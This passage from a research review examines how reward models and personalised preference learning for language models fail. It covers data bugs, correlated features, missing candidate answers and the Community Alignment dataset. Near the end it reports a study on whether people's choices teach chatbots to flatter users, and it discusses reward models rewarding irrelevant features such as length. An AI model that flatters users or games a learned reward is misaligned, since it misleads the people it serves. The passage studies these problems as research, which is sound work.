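LoRe's published results were much better than the ones above. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the difference to a bug in the data-preparation code, and say that private correspondence with the LoRe team supports this explanation. The code stored the chosen response as ordinary text and the rejected one as a list, so the rejected response reached the model with brackets and quotation marks that gave away which one it was. With the bug fixed, accuracy on held-out choices fell from about 98 percent to about 59 percent, level with the pretrained reward model.

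They also found that the code took its reference direction from an internal layer of the pretrained model instead of the layer that produces the reward. The LoRe team doesn't appear to have replied publicly. LoRe's published accuracy on PRISM was 71 percent rather than 98, so it isn't clear how the bug led to that figure.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) independently tested LoRe on PRISM with a different underlying model and found a similar result. LoRe scored 60.0 percent, and an ordinary reward model that treats everyone alike scored 60.1. LoRe did gain a point or two on a dataset of Reddit summaries, so the approach can sometimes help with real people.

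The same comparison shows a drawback of signed weights. On simulated users with very diverse tastes, Shenfeld's method predicted 94.4 percent of the choices of users it had trained on, but only 81.1 percent for new users. For new users, LoRe predicted 88.6 percent and the ordinary reward model 90.5 percent. Signed weights allow many more profiles, and a few choices may not be enough to pick the right one. However, the benchmark favours LoRe's rule, because each simulated user is a weighted average of ten existing reward models, with no negative weights.

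### Methods that state their uncertainty

If a few choices can mislead the fit, the software should at least know how unsure it is. Shenfeld and colleagues compute a region that should contain the newcomer's true weights λ, and choose each question to shrink it where it is widest. Fifteen questions chosen this way were worth more than 40 random ones. The size of the region depends on the matrix

$$H = \sum_{s} \sigma'(\lambda\cdot\phi_s)\,\phi_s\phi_s^{\top} + \beta I$$

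where φ_*s* is the difference in features between the two responses in question *s*, β (here a fixed constant, not the rationality parameter) keeps the weights small, and σ′ is the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve. The slope is steepest, at 0.25, where the model expects a coin flip.

Suppose there is one feature, every question has a difference of 1, and β is 1. After 100 questions, *H* is 11.5 for a customer whose estimated weight is 2, and 26 for a customer whose answers look random and whose estimated weight is 0. The region's width is inversely proportional to the square root of *H*, so the estimate is more precise for the second customer. That is reasonable for the weight on this feature, but the second customer may have been choosing consistently by something that isn't in the basis, and the region wouldn't show it. The guarantee that the region contains the true weights assumes that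 such weights exist.

The choice of questions makes this worse. The software generates pairs of responses that differ along the combination of known features for which its estimate is least certain, so the questions are poorly suited to finding a feature it lacks.

In a study with 28 volunteers, Shenfeld and colleagues used basis rewards learned from simulated users who varied in seven traits, such as whether they liked long answers. After 15 choices from each volunteer, the personalised answers beat GPT-4o's standard ones 67 percent of the time, with a confidence interval from 57 to 77 percent. The volunteers didn't come from the simulated population, so the method worked beyond the users it was trained on. But it could win even if a volunteer cared about only one or two of the seven traits, and the result doesn't show whether it captured anything else they valued. The paper's PRISM results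 are less informative about real people, because language models supplied many of the preference labels.

Lee and colleagues describe each user by a bell curve in a shared preference space instead of a single point. Their method, variational reward factorisation (VRF), has a neural network turn each of the user's choices into a bell curve with its own spread σ_*i*, and combines them by

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_u^2} = \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}$$

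Four choices with a spread of 1 each give a combined spread of 0.5, whether they all indicate the same taste or contradict each other. The network can assign a larger spread to a choice that looks ambiguous, but it processes each choice separately.

VRF then measures the squared distance *D_k* from the user's curve to the curve of each basis reward, and sets the weights in proportion to exp(−*D_k*/τ), where τ is a constant. As in LoRe, this keeps the user in the convex hull. The weights depend only on the differences between the squared distances. With τ at 1, a new user at squared distances of 1 and 2 from two basis rewards gets weights of 73 and 27 percent, and so does a new user at 101 and 102. The second user is far from both basis rewards, but the weights don't show it. The squared distances, which VRF has already computed, would show it, but they might not work as a warning because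 training also pulls users' curves towards the familiar ones.

A further correction makes VRF's predictions more cautious when the basis rewards disagree. If two of them have equal weight and give differences of +3 and −1 between two responses, the average is 1. That would normally mean a 73 percent chance that the user picks the first response, but VRF lowers this to 65 percent. If all the weight is on one basis reward, VRF makes no correction because there is no disagreement. The robot's software put all the weight for the customer with confidential files on the desk on "wants it done fast", so the prediction for that customer would be wrong and its confidence would not be reduced.

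VRF's probabilities are mostly better calibrated than those of an ordinary reward model. On PRISM, the typical gap between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 to 2.7 points, though it rose slightly on one version of the Reddit data. VRF also predicted 61.6 percent of newcomers' choices on PRISM, compared with 60.2 percent for the ordinary model. This gain seems at odds with the null result for RBD, but it may not come from information about individuals. VRF's lead over the next best method was largest when each newcomer had supplied only one choice, which reveals little about a person. Predicting people's choices with someone else's weights, as Eldagla and colleagues did, would help show whether the gain depends on information about individuals.

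### Newcomers outside the span

No study appears to have tested these methods on users deliberately placed outside the span of the basis. Barreto and colleagues come closest. They say their model can adapt to people whose preferences the training data don't reflect, and they tested it on 500 new artificial users. But they drew those users the same way as the training raters, by deciding at random whether each one liked or disliked each of the 13 features. The new users often combined familiar likes and dislikes in new ways, so this tests recombination within the span.

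In another experiment, they treated existing reward models as the users. They trained on all but one of a group of eight or ten, then fitted the held-out model from 50 of its choices. Their method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. The held-out model may well have rewarded something that the others did not, but the models had all learned from human preference data and tended to agree. The results don't show how far each held-out model lay from the span of the rest.

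A direct test would be fairly easy with Eldagla and colleagues' invented users. One could remove every user who cares about one of the ten concepts, train on the rest, and then add a new user who cares only about that concept. The concepts would first have to be made less entangled, or the remaining ones would partly stand in for the missing one. Fitting RBD to 200 users takes about three minutes without a graphics card, so the test would need little compute.

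The formulas suggest that Shenfeld's region would shrink around weights near zero, VRF would return some mix of familiar tastes, and RBD would fall back on the shared direction plus a little noise. The concept missing from the basis rewards would still be present in the 4,096 numbers that describe each response, so a developer who noticed the misfit could add a basis reward for it. To fit that reward, the newcomer would have to make many more choices than fitting a few weights takes, and make them between responses that differ in that concept.

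## Reward models trained on preferences whose causes move together

Responses that differ in one quality usually differ in others too. Answers that follow the user's instructions tend to be more truthful, and thorough answers tend to be long. When someone picks such an answer, their choice doesn't show which quality they wanted. A reward model can predict the choice correctly while rewarding the wrong quality, as in Armstrong's example of the smiling faces labelled "happy". This error affects the model's scores only when a response has one quality without the other.

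*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats this as a problem of causal inference. In a drug trial, each patient receives a treatment and the doctors record an outcome. Here the treatment is a prompt *x* and two responses, *y* and *y*′. The outcome *L* is the person's choice, which is 1 for *y* and 0 for *y*′. Each person also has potential outcomes, which are the choices they would make if they saw other prompts and responses. The reward model has to predict these, but the data contain only the choices people made between the responses they were shown.

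### When recorded choices can stand in for unrecorded ones

Three conditions are together enough to make this possible. Consistency means that the recorded choice is the one the person would make when shown those texts. Unconfoundedness means that nothing unobserved affects both which texts people see and what they choose. Positivity, the condition from the robot company's records of homes with and without children, here requires every combination of a prompt and two responses to have had some chance of appearing. If all three hold, then

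$$\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid X=x,\, Y=y,\, Y'=y']$$

The left side is the share of all people who would pick *y* if they saw these texts, and the right side is the share who picked it among those who did see them. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this share into a difference in reward.

Unconfoundedness easily fails when people write their own prompts. In one of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's examples, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like them. A model fitted to everyone's choices could learn that niche questions deserve jargon. If a patient with a rare disease asked such a question, the model would favour an answer the patient might not understand. Developers can fit the choices of experts and other users separately, but positivity then has to hold within each group, so some experts must see plain answers and some patients must see technical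 ones.

Positivity can't hold for raw text. Even with only ten possible words at each position, there would be 10^100 possible hundred-word answers, and in a typical dataset one person sees each answer.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited set of features determines the reward, which they call latent sufficiency. Some features belong to the prompt, such as its topic, and others to the response, such as its length or whether it correctly answers the prompt. Positivity then has to hold only for the features:

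$$0 < P(Z^X = z^X,\; Z^T = z^T,\; Z'^T = z'^T) < 1$$

Here *Z^X* stands for the features of the prompt, and *Z^T* and *Z*′*^T* stand for the features of the two responses. When this condition, called latent positivity, holds, a model can predict the choice between two new texts from earlier choices between texts with the same features.

This requirement is much weaker but still demanding. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 kinds of response and about a million ordered pairs, and some kinds are rare. For instance, complete answers are seldom succinct, and questions about work seldom get informal answers. Developers also don't start with a list of the right features, so the model has to learn them from the same choices. If it misses one that people care about, like the privacy of the customer with the confidential files, latent positivity for the other features won't help.

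### Truthful answers that also follow instructions

To measure the effect of correlated features, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores responses from 0 to 5 on qualities including truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and used it to pick the better response in each pair.

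They then built four training sets of 15,000 pairs. In the first, a response's advantage in truthfulness was unrelated to its advantage in instruction-following. In the other three, the correlation between the two advantages was 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The reward model was a small neural network that received Llama-3-8B's numerical representations of the texts but not the scores. They ran two tests, one on new pairs with the same correlation as in training and one only on conflicting pairs, in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

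| Correlation in training | Conflicting pairs expected in training | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the correlation rose, accuracy fell by 1.7 points on familiar data but by 6.7 points on conflicting pairs. Conflicting pairs were harder even without correlation in training, probably because the two responses' advantages partly cancel out, leaving a smaller difference in reward. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so a developer who used it unchanged would have a correlation close to the one in the third row. An ordinary test on held-out data would show about 68 percent accuracy and would not reveal the weakness on conflicting pairs.

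Only conflicting pairs reveal how much each quality matters. If one response is better on both, it wins under any positive weights. But suppose response A scores 2 points higher on truthfulness and 1 point lower on instruction-following. Under the true weights, A's advantage is 2/4 − 3/4 = −0.25, so it loses. Under equal weights its advantage would be +0.5, and it would win. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that if the score differences follow a bell curve with correlation ρ, the share of conflicting pairs is

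$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

which gives the second column of the table. At a correlation of 0.9, a training set of 15,000 pairs would contain about 2,150 conflicting ones, compared with 7,500 at zero.

They describe this as a near-violation of positivity. Every combination could still occur, so unlimited data would identify the true weights. Accuracy falls because informative examples are scarce. By the formula above, a developer would need about 52,000 pairs at a correlation of 0.9 to get 7,500 conflicting ones. If the correlation were perfect, no number of pairs would be enough.

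More data of the same kind may not be enough even at 0.9. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier theory about direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. The theory shows that reliance on irrelevant features can persist with unlimited data from the same source. Training can give weight to an irrelevant feature because preferred responses have more of it on average, or because it is correlated with a feature that matters. This result is compatible with unlimited data leading to the true weights when the model correctly describes how people choose. Otherwise, the data lead only to the best-fitting wrong weights, as in Berk's theorem.

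### Labellers whose goals determine their prompts

The second experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset with two parts. In one, people asked for help and chose the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour, and the less harmful response is recorded as preferred. The person's goal is therefore a confounder, because it affected both the prompts and the recorded preferences.

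Kobalczyk and van der Schaar asked what people focused on helpfulness would choose if they saw the provocative prompts, and the reverse. The original data contain none of these crossed cases, but Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels for them in 2024. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied the share of crossed cases among 30,000 training examples and compared three designs. Each design received the person's goal but not the type of prompt.

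The base design is a single network that takes the goal as an extra input. The multihead design has a shared network that turns each text into 512 numbers, followed by a separate scoring network for each goal. The adversarial design adds another network that is trained to predict the goal from those 512 numbers, while the shared network is trained to make that prediction fail. Because the goal and the type of prompt are correlated in training, this should remove information about the type of prompt from the 512 numbers.

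| Crossed cases in training | Base, accuracy on crossed cases | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 10% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 20% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

When training included no crossed cases, all three designs did only slightly better than chance, and the two remedies did slightly worse than the base design. The part of the multihead model that scores helpfulness had never been trained on a provocative prompt, and a different architecture can't supply the missing evidence.

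The remedies do make better use of a few crossed cases. With 20 percent crossed cases in training, the adversarial design did better than the base design with 50 percent. A developer who can't randomise which prompts people judge could therefore still gain a lot by asking them to judge some they wouldn't have written.

On ordinary cases, where the goal matched the type of prompt, the adversarial design scored 68.4 percent when trained without crossed cases and 66.3 percent when they made up half of the training data. Testing on the data as collected would therefore favour the model trained without crossed cases, even though it fails on them.

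Developers probably face a harder problem than the one in this experiment, because the models had access to each person's goal, which developers usually don't know. Public datasets do seem to reflect different goals. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found in *What's in My Human Feedback?* that the preferred responses in HH-RLHF tended to decline violent or illegal requests. But on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points. Developers who combine such datasets may confuse what people want with where their prompts came from.

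### If the effects of features simply add up

The three conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out, so other assumptions could replace some of the missing combinations. One is that the prompt and the response contribute to the reward separately:

$$R(x,y) = f_1(z^T) + f_2(z^X)$$

Both responses answer the same prompt, so *f*₂ is the same for both and cancels out when someone compares them. What a model learned about responses to one type of prompt would then apply to every other type, so crossed cases would be unnecessary.

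Kobalczyk and van der Schaar believe that effects are rarely additive. Their example is conciseness, which people want more of in a summary than in creative writing. Suppose the ideal conciseness is 8 out of 10 for a summary and 3 for a story, and the reward falls by 0.1 times the squared distance from the ideal. Between two responses with conciseness 7 and 4, people would choose the more concise one 82 percent of the time for a summary and 18 percent for a story. A model that learned only from summaries and assumed additive effects would predict 82 percent for both.

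This argument also raises a doubt about the adversarial design, which removes information about the type of prompt. The model may need that information if people want something different from a response when the prompt is dangerous. The design still improved accuracy in this experiment, so the benefit here was evidently larger than any harm from losing the information.

Assuming that the features of a response have additive effects can also help fill a gap in the training data, but only if those features sometimes vary separately. It did so for the cleaning routine that was both fast and tidy. In the UltraFeedback experiment, accuracy on conflicting pairs fell as the correlation rose, even though the true reward was additive.

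### Creating comparisons that separate the features

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting different data. For example, a developer could generate two responses to the same prompt that differ in only one feature, and ask people to choose between them. Movva and colleagues' method could help developers plan, since it finds the main ways paired responses differ before anyone labels them. It could show whether two qualities ever vary separately, or whether a quality varies at all.

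*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) creates such comparisons without asking people. A language model lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one attribute at a time. The method also pairs existing answers with an unrelated question and labels them as equally good, which trains the reward model to ignore differences such as length. The method improved average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4 percent.

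Moya and colleagues also add ties, pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in irrelevant features. A tie changes the model only if the model gives the two responses different scores. In their simplified setting, the correction is proportional to tanh(*m*/2), where *m* is the difference between the scores. A difference of 2 produces 76 percent of the maximum correction, and a difference of 0.2 produces 10 percent. Selecting the ties with the largest score differences reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as a larger random selection did.

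Both methods require someone to decide in advance what is relevant, which is a problem if people disagree. Suppose the robot company assumed nobody cares about the camera, and added ties between cleaning routines that differed only in whether it was on. Training would then push the weight on privacy towards zero, even if some customers' choices had started to show that privacy mattered. The model would become more robust for most customers but worse for the one with the confidential files.

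### Asking people why they chose

A person's stated reason for a preference could show which difference mattered to them. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red when the task was to pick it up and always blue when the task was to place it, and the test swapped these colours.

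Their method represents each movement of the arm as a vector φ, and uses a language model to turn the reason "the cube is larger" into another vector, ψ. It then splits φ into a part that lies along ψ and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

For example, if φ is (3, 4) and ψ is (1, 0), the two parts are (3, 0) and (0, 4). In the more successful version, training makes the first part explain the person's choice and pushes the second part to contribute equally to both options' rewards.

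After the colours were swapped, a model trained on both tasks without reasons correctly predicted 60 percent of the preferences for picking up a cube, while the new method predicted 82 percent. The new method still predicted 78 percent when only a quarter of the comparisons included reasons. A model that used the reasons as an additional training signal, but without the constraint on the remainder, predicted only 62 percent. With 2,000 comparisons per task instead of 200, the new method reached 91 percent, while the models without this constraint barely improved.

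The reason may not have been enough on its own, though. The vector for "the cube is larger" doesn't specify what a larger cube looks like, so training on a single task could have linked it to the colour red. But the same reason applied in one task where the larger cube was red and another where it was blue, so the tasks had size in common, not colour. The reason probably helped by indicating that both tasks depended on the same feature. If size and colour had always varied together, it might have helped much less. The reasons were also synthetic and always correct.

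Real people's reasons are less precise. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said they wanted with how they rated 29,347 responses. People who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. But participants' reasons for choosing a response were related more to how they perceived it than to measurable features of the text. Someone who says they chose an answer because it was helpful may be right, but that doesn't tell a developer which features made it seem helpful.

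Software can instead suggest possible reasons and let people correct them. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) used a language model to find ten named dimensions for moral dilemmas, such as privacy and efficiency, and ten for films. They then fitted each person's weights on these dimensions from 20 choices. Using the named dimensions rather than ten random directions improved accuracy by 8.1 points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films.

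Some participants also saw the reasons the software had inferred from each choice and could remove any that were wrong. This added another 4.5 points on dilemmas but did not help on films (a change of −0.7 points). People still preferred the film profiles that included their corrections, so their approval was poor evidence that the software had understood them better. They also couldn't add dimensions, so someone who cared about something outside the ten could reject every wrong explanation but couldn't give the right one.

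### Moving preferences to a new domain

Examples from the domain where people will use the model can also add information. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained language models on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. An AI judge compared each output with a human-written summary. Llama-3.1-8B trained with direct preference optimisation won 90 percent of these comparisons on Reddit posts and 58 percent on news.

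The researchers then created preferences for news by having a larger model write summaries and labelling these as better than the human ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on the larger model's summaries raised the win rate on news to 83 percent, and a tenth of the data worked just as well. But the outputs became much more alike, and the labels added no evidence about what people wanted, because they rewarded imitation of the larger model. Another AI model judged the outputs, so the 83 percent mostly shows that this judge rated the larger model's style highly.

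They also trained models on preferences from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested them on questions from a cooking forum. Win rates were about the same as on engineering questions, which suggests that people in both forums value qualities such as clarity. But when asked whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey add flavour, a model tuned on the engineers' preferences mostly explained how the vegetables soak up fat and prevent smoke and oven fires. The researchers note that the judge often scored such answers as helpful.

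## Preference surveys that never offer the answer some people want

Comparisons that separate one feature from another help only if one of the answers has the feature in question. People who rate a chatbot usually choose from a short list of answers that a language model wrote. If none of the answers reflects what a person values, they pick the closest one, and the record doesn't show that they wanted something else.

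*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. Suppose the model offers four secular replies that differ only in warmth. A devout person and an atheist who like warmth equally will then make the same choices with the same probabilities. Similarly, the customer with the confidential files answered like someone who cares only about speed when none of the choices differed in privacy.

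This violates positivity because some comparisons have no chance of appearing. Even if half the participants are devout, the data can't show whether they prefer a religious reply to a secular one when the survey never offers that choice. Recruiting more diverse participants therefore doesn't solve the problem.

### A survey with the missing answers put in

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, first ran a small exploratory study to find out what people would choose if they had the option. About 200 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India) judged answers to ten prompts, and could describe a better answer if none suited them. They also wrote their ideal answers to four more prompts.

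Two dimensions stood out in what these people wanted. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel identified both in 2005 as the main ways in which answers to the World Values Survey differ. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and acceptance of social change. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first and go with low trust and low tolerance, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy, diversity and a say in public decisions.

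For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" and "Help me talk to my mom", and picked one of four answers to each. Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B wrote all four, one of which was its ordinary answer. For the other three, the researchers told the model to write from different perspectives on a value dimension, then selected one answer for each end of the dimension and one balanced answer. About 70 percent of the prompts tested one of Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions.

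Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices, with a secular-rational or self-expression choice counted as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice as 0. In all five countries the scores centred near "balanced", though many people scored well above or below that. The countries barely differed, although the same two dimensions separate them clearly when people answer questions about God, abortion or national pride. Giving each country its own chatbot would therefore miss most of the variation in what people prefer for everyday requests.

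Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, and used GPT-4o to classify which way each answer leaned relative to the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the corner for secular-rational and self-expression values. Forty-one percent of the people met or exceeded the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions.

That figure is less reliable than it looks. People often chose Llama's ordinary answer (61 percent of the time in the United States and 35 percent in India). The main analysis leaves those choices out because the ordinary answer usually leaned towards self-expression or secular-rational values, which gave that side two of the four options. As a result, the typical American's score rests on about three choices per dimension, if the prompts were evenly divided. Someone who picked at random among the other three answers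 would score at most a third or at least two thirds about three times in four. Some of the spread among people must therefore be chance. Each model's score averages over far more prompts, which by itself makes it vary less.

The models cluster in one corner, while the average person is near the middle. Chance can't explain this gap, but leaving out the ordinary answers explains part of it. When Zhang and colleagues put those answers back, people's scores shifted towards self-expression, but a substantial share in every country still leaned towards survival values, and the balance between traditional and secular-rational values remained. It still seems safe to conclude that many people choose answers the models seldom give, though 41 percent isn't a precise measure of how many. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figure may also differ for current ones.

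### How often four answers leave a value out

Developers usually gather candidate answers by temperature sampling, running a model several times on the same prompt with some randomness in its choice of words. On average across models, a set of four answers included at least one traditional answer only 15 percent of the time and at least one survival-oriented answer 30 percent of the time.

If every answer had the same chance of being traditional, finding a traditional answer in 15 percent of four-answer sets would imply a chance of about 4 percent per answer, since 1 − 0.96⁴ is about 0.15. At that rate, each prompt would need about 23 answers to have a 60 percent chance of including a traditional one, and few people would read that many before choosing.

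Raising the temperature isn't a dependable fix either, because Zhang and colleagues found that coverage of these values didn't rise steadily with it. Responses that differ in wording often say the same thing. When the prompt was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four of GPT-4o's answers began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

### Training on candidates that hardly differ

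To test how much this matters for learning, the researchers used PRISM's opening prompts, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing. They compared three sources of candidate answers: ordinary sampling from Llama-3.3-70B, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and sets of four answers that Llama wrote together when told to make them represent diverse values. PRISM's models are not the same 21 as in the survey comparison, which included some released after PRISM.

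A GPT-4o judge played the part of a person who cares about one value and always chooses accordingly. It picked the most traditional candidate for every prompt, for instance, with ties broken arbitrarily. The researchers then tried to steer two Llama models towards that value in four ways:

- **Prompting** shows the model ten prompts with the preferred answers.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains it to imitate the preferred answers.
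- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** trains it to favour preferred answers over rejected ones.
- **Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)** has it write several answers of its own and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

The same judge compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model, so a win rate of 50 percent means that training had no net effect. These are the results for DPO with the smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B:

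| Value to learn | Ordinary answers from one model | Ordinary answers from 21 models | Varied answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Across the three kinds of fine-tuning and both models, win rates ranged from 43 to 68 percent with ordinary candidates and from 55 to 96 percent with varied ones. Prompting was less reliable. Prompting the smaller model with ten survival-oriented examples from the varied sets gave a win rate of 43 percent, compared with 49 percent for examples from PRISM's original answers. This was the only one of 32 combinations of value, method and model in which the varied candidates didn't give the highest win rate.

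Varied candidates also helped with secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models already favoured, because a method that learns from comparisons needs answers that differ. If all four candidates are equally secular, the judge's choice is arbitrary, and training on it teaches the model nothing about secular values. A similar problem probably limits GRPO, even though it can use the judge during training. If all the answers a model writes for a prompt earn the same score, none is above average, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce.

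In the GRPO comparison, the penalty for moving away from the original model was not the same for every model. The researchers adjusted it to stop models from collapsing, because with a low penalty, models trained on PRISM's original answers replied "no" to almost everything. In several cases the models trained on varied candidates had a lower penalty and so more freedom to change. But when the smaller model learned traditional values from Llama's answers, the penalty was the same for ordinary and varied answers, and the win rate was 51 percent with the ordinary ones and 83 percent with the varied ones, so the difference in penalties can't account for the whole effect.

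Zhang and colleagues write that standard methods "cannot learn" these values from ordinary candidates, but their own results are a little better than that. GRPO reached 65 percent on survival values using PRISM's original answers, so informative comparisons did exist, though they were rare. Real people would have been worse than the judge at supplying them, because people care about many things at once and don't choose consistently. No person took part in these experiments, so a high win rate shows that a model moved towards what GPT-4o considers traditional, which may not be what a religious user would want to read.

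### Why one model could do better than 21

The varied answers came from the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." It didn't mention religion, security or either of the two dimensions. Yet the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30 to 53 percent.

Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. In ordinary sampling the four answers are independent, so each is most likely to be the model's most common answer. Using several models doesn't change this if their most common answers are similar. If four models each have a 4 percent chance of giving a traditional answer, a set with one answer from each has only a 15 percent chance of including a traditional answer. PRISM's 21 models helped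 somewhat with traditional and survival values, presumably because they didn't all tend to give the same answers.

Negative correlation can't be the whole explanation. If 4 percent of answers are traditional, they can cover at most 16 percent of sets of four, even with never more than one in a set. Reaching 60 percent requires at least 15 percent of answers to be traditional. If the chance of a traditional answer is about the same for every prompt, the instruction must have made the model write nearly four times as many traditional answers, as well as distribute them better.

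Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have learned about these values but don't express them by default. The survey supports this, since Llama wrote the traditional and survival-oriented answers that people chose. Some of the 21 models also shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. For example, when asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, Llama-3.1-8B praised civic engagement and inclusivity in English but emphasised free access and saving time in Hindi.

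This differs from the robot arm, which had no feature for the cup's distance from the table and so could not represent what the person wanted. The language models could represent the missing values and learned them once the candidates differed, so the problem was in the data. That problem is much easier to fix, but a developer who looked only at the finished model could easily mistake one problem for the other, because in both cases the model doesn't account for what the person wants.

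### Someone has to think of what to vary

Even with the instruction, 40 percent of sets had no traditional answer and 47 percent had no survival-oriented one. The researchers could calculate these figures only because they had names for the values and a judge that could recognise them. They could not do the same for a value nobody has thought of.

An open instruction such as "diverse values" leaves the choice of which dimensions to vary to the model. If the cleaning robot's company asked a language model for four diverse cleaning routines, they would probably differ in speed, thoroughness and noise. A routine that kept the camera out of the study would appear only if the model happened to include one. The company could ask for one explicitly, but only if someone there already knew that privacy mattered to some customers. Zhang and colleagues accept that, for this reason, their positive result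 is weaker than their negative one. They showed that varied candidates help with two well-known dimensions, but they offer only examples of varied answers, and no measurements, to suggest that the benefit extends further.

Varied answers may also differ in how natural they sound. One of Llama's varied answers to the user who was procrastinating began "As someone who values productivity", which sounds odd coming from a chatbot. If a model writes worse when it departs from its defaults, people may reject an answer for its style even though they share the values it expresses. The data would then understate how many people hold those values.

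Letting people write the missing answer, as in the exploratory study, avoids relying on the model to generate it. This method is slow, and the researchers had to classify the answers by hand, but someone who wants a religious reply can write one.

### The dataset and what others have made of it

After these experiments, Zhang and colleagues used the same approach to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Eldagla and colleagues, who found no benefit from per-user rewards on this dataset, describe it as a study of 15,000 people, which is the size of the survey. In the first turn of each conversation, the annotators chose among three varied answers and one ordinary one, and in later turns among four varied answers. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged each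 of 2,582 prompts. The annotators explained their choice in 44 percent of comparisons, and these explanations could reveal wishes that none of the candidate answers met.

The dataset still left out people who knew no English, because the instructions were in English and the company's auditors had to read the explanations. Many people over 55 had trouble with the software and needed help by video call. In each country, between 74 and 82 percent of annotators had completed post-secondary education. The researchers provide subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance education. This may affect models trained on the data. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on the English part and found that it tended to fit the choices of under-represented education groups less well, which the overall average concealed.

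The form of the question is another limitation. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that annotators marked only their favourite of the four answers, so the order of the other three is unknown. The data also can't show whether the favourite was any good. PRISM's participants, by contrast, rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", according to *PRISM-X* (2026). Someone who rates all four answers near "Terrible" signals that the answer they want is missing. A dataset that combined varied candidates with ratings could therefore catch some of the values that the model didn't generate.

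In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied whether people's choices teach chatbots to flatter, using Community Alignment, a dataset several of them had worked on. They scored how much each answer agreed with the user, then subtracted the share of comparisons in which people chose the less agreeable answer from the share in which they chose the more agreeable one. The difference was 1.5 points in Community Alignment, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from the public, and 10.6 in HH-RLHF. They suggest that representative annotators and more diverse candidate answers may help capture people's objections to flattery.

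Part of the difference arises because more pairs were equally agreeable in Community Alignment (70 percent) than in Chatbot Arena (52 percent) or HH-RLHF (40 percent). Asking for diverse values evidently didn't produce answers that varied much in how far they agreed with the user. Among pairs that did differ, people chose the more agreeable answer 52 percent of the time in Community Alignment and 59 percent in the other two datasets, so some difference remains. But the annotators and their instructions also differed, and the comparison can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of which candidate answers were offered.

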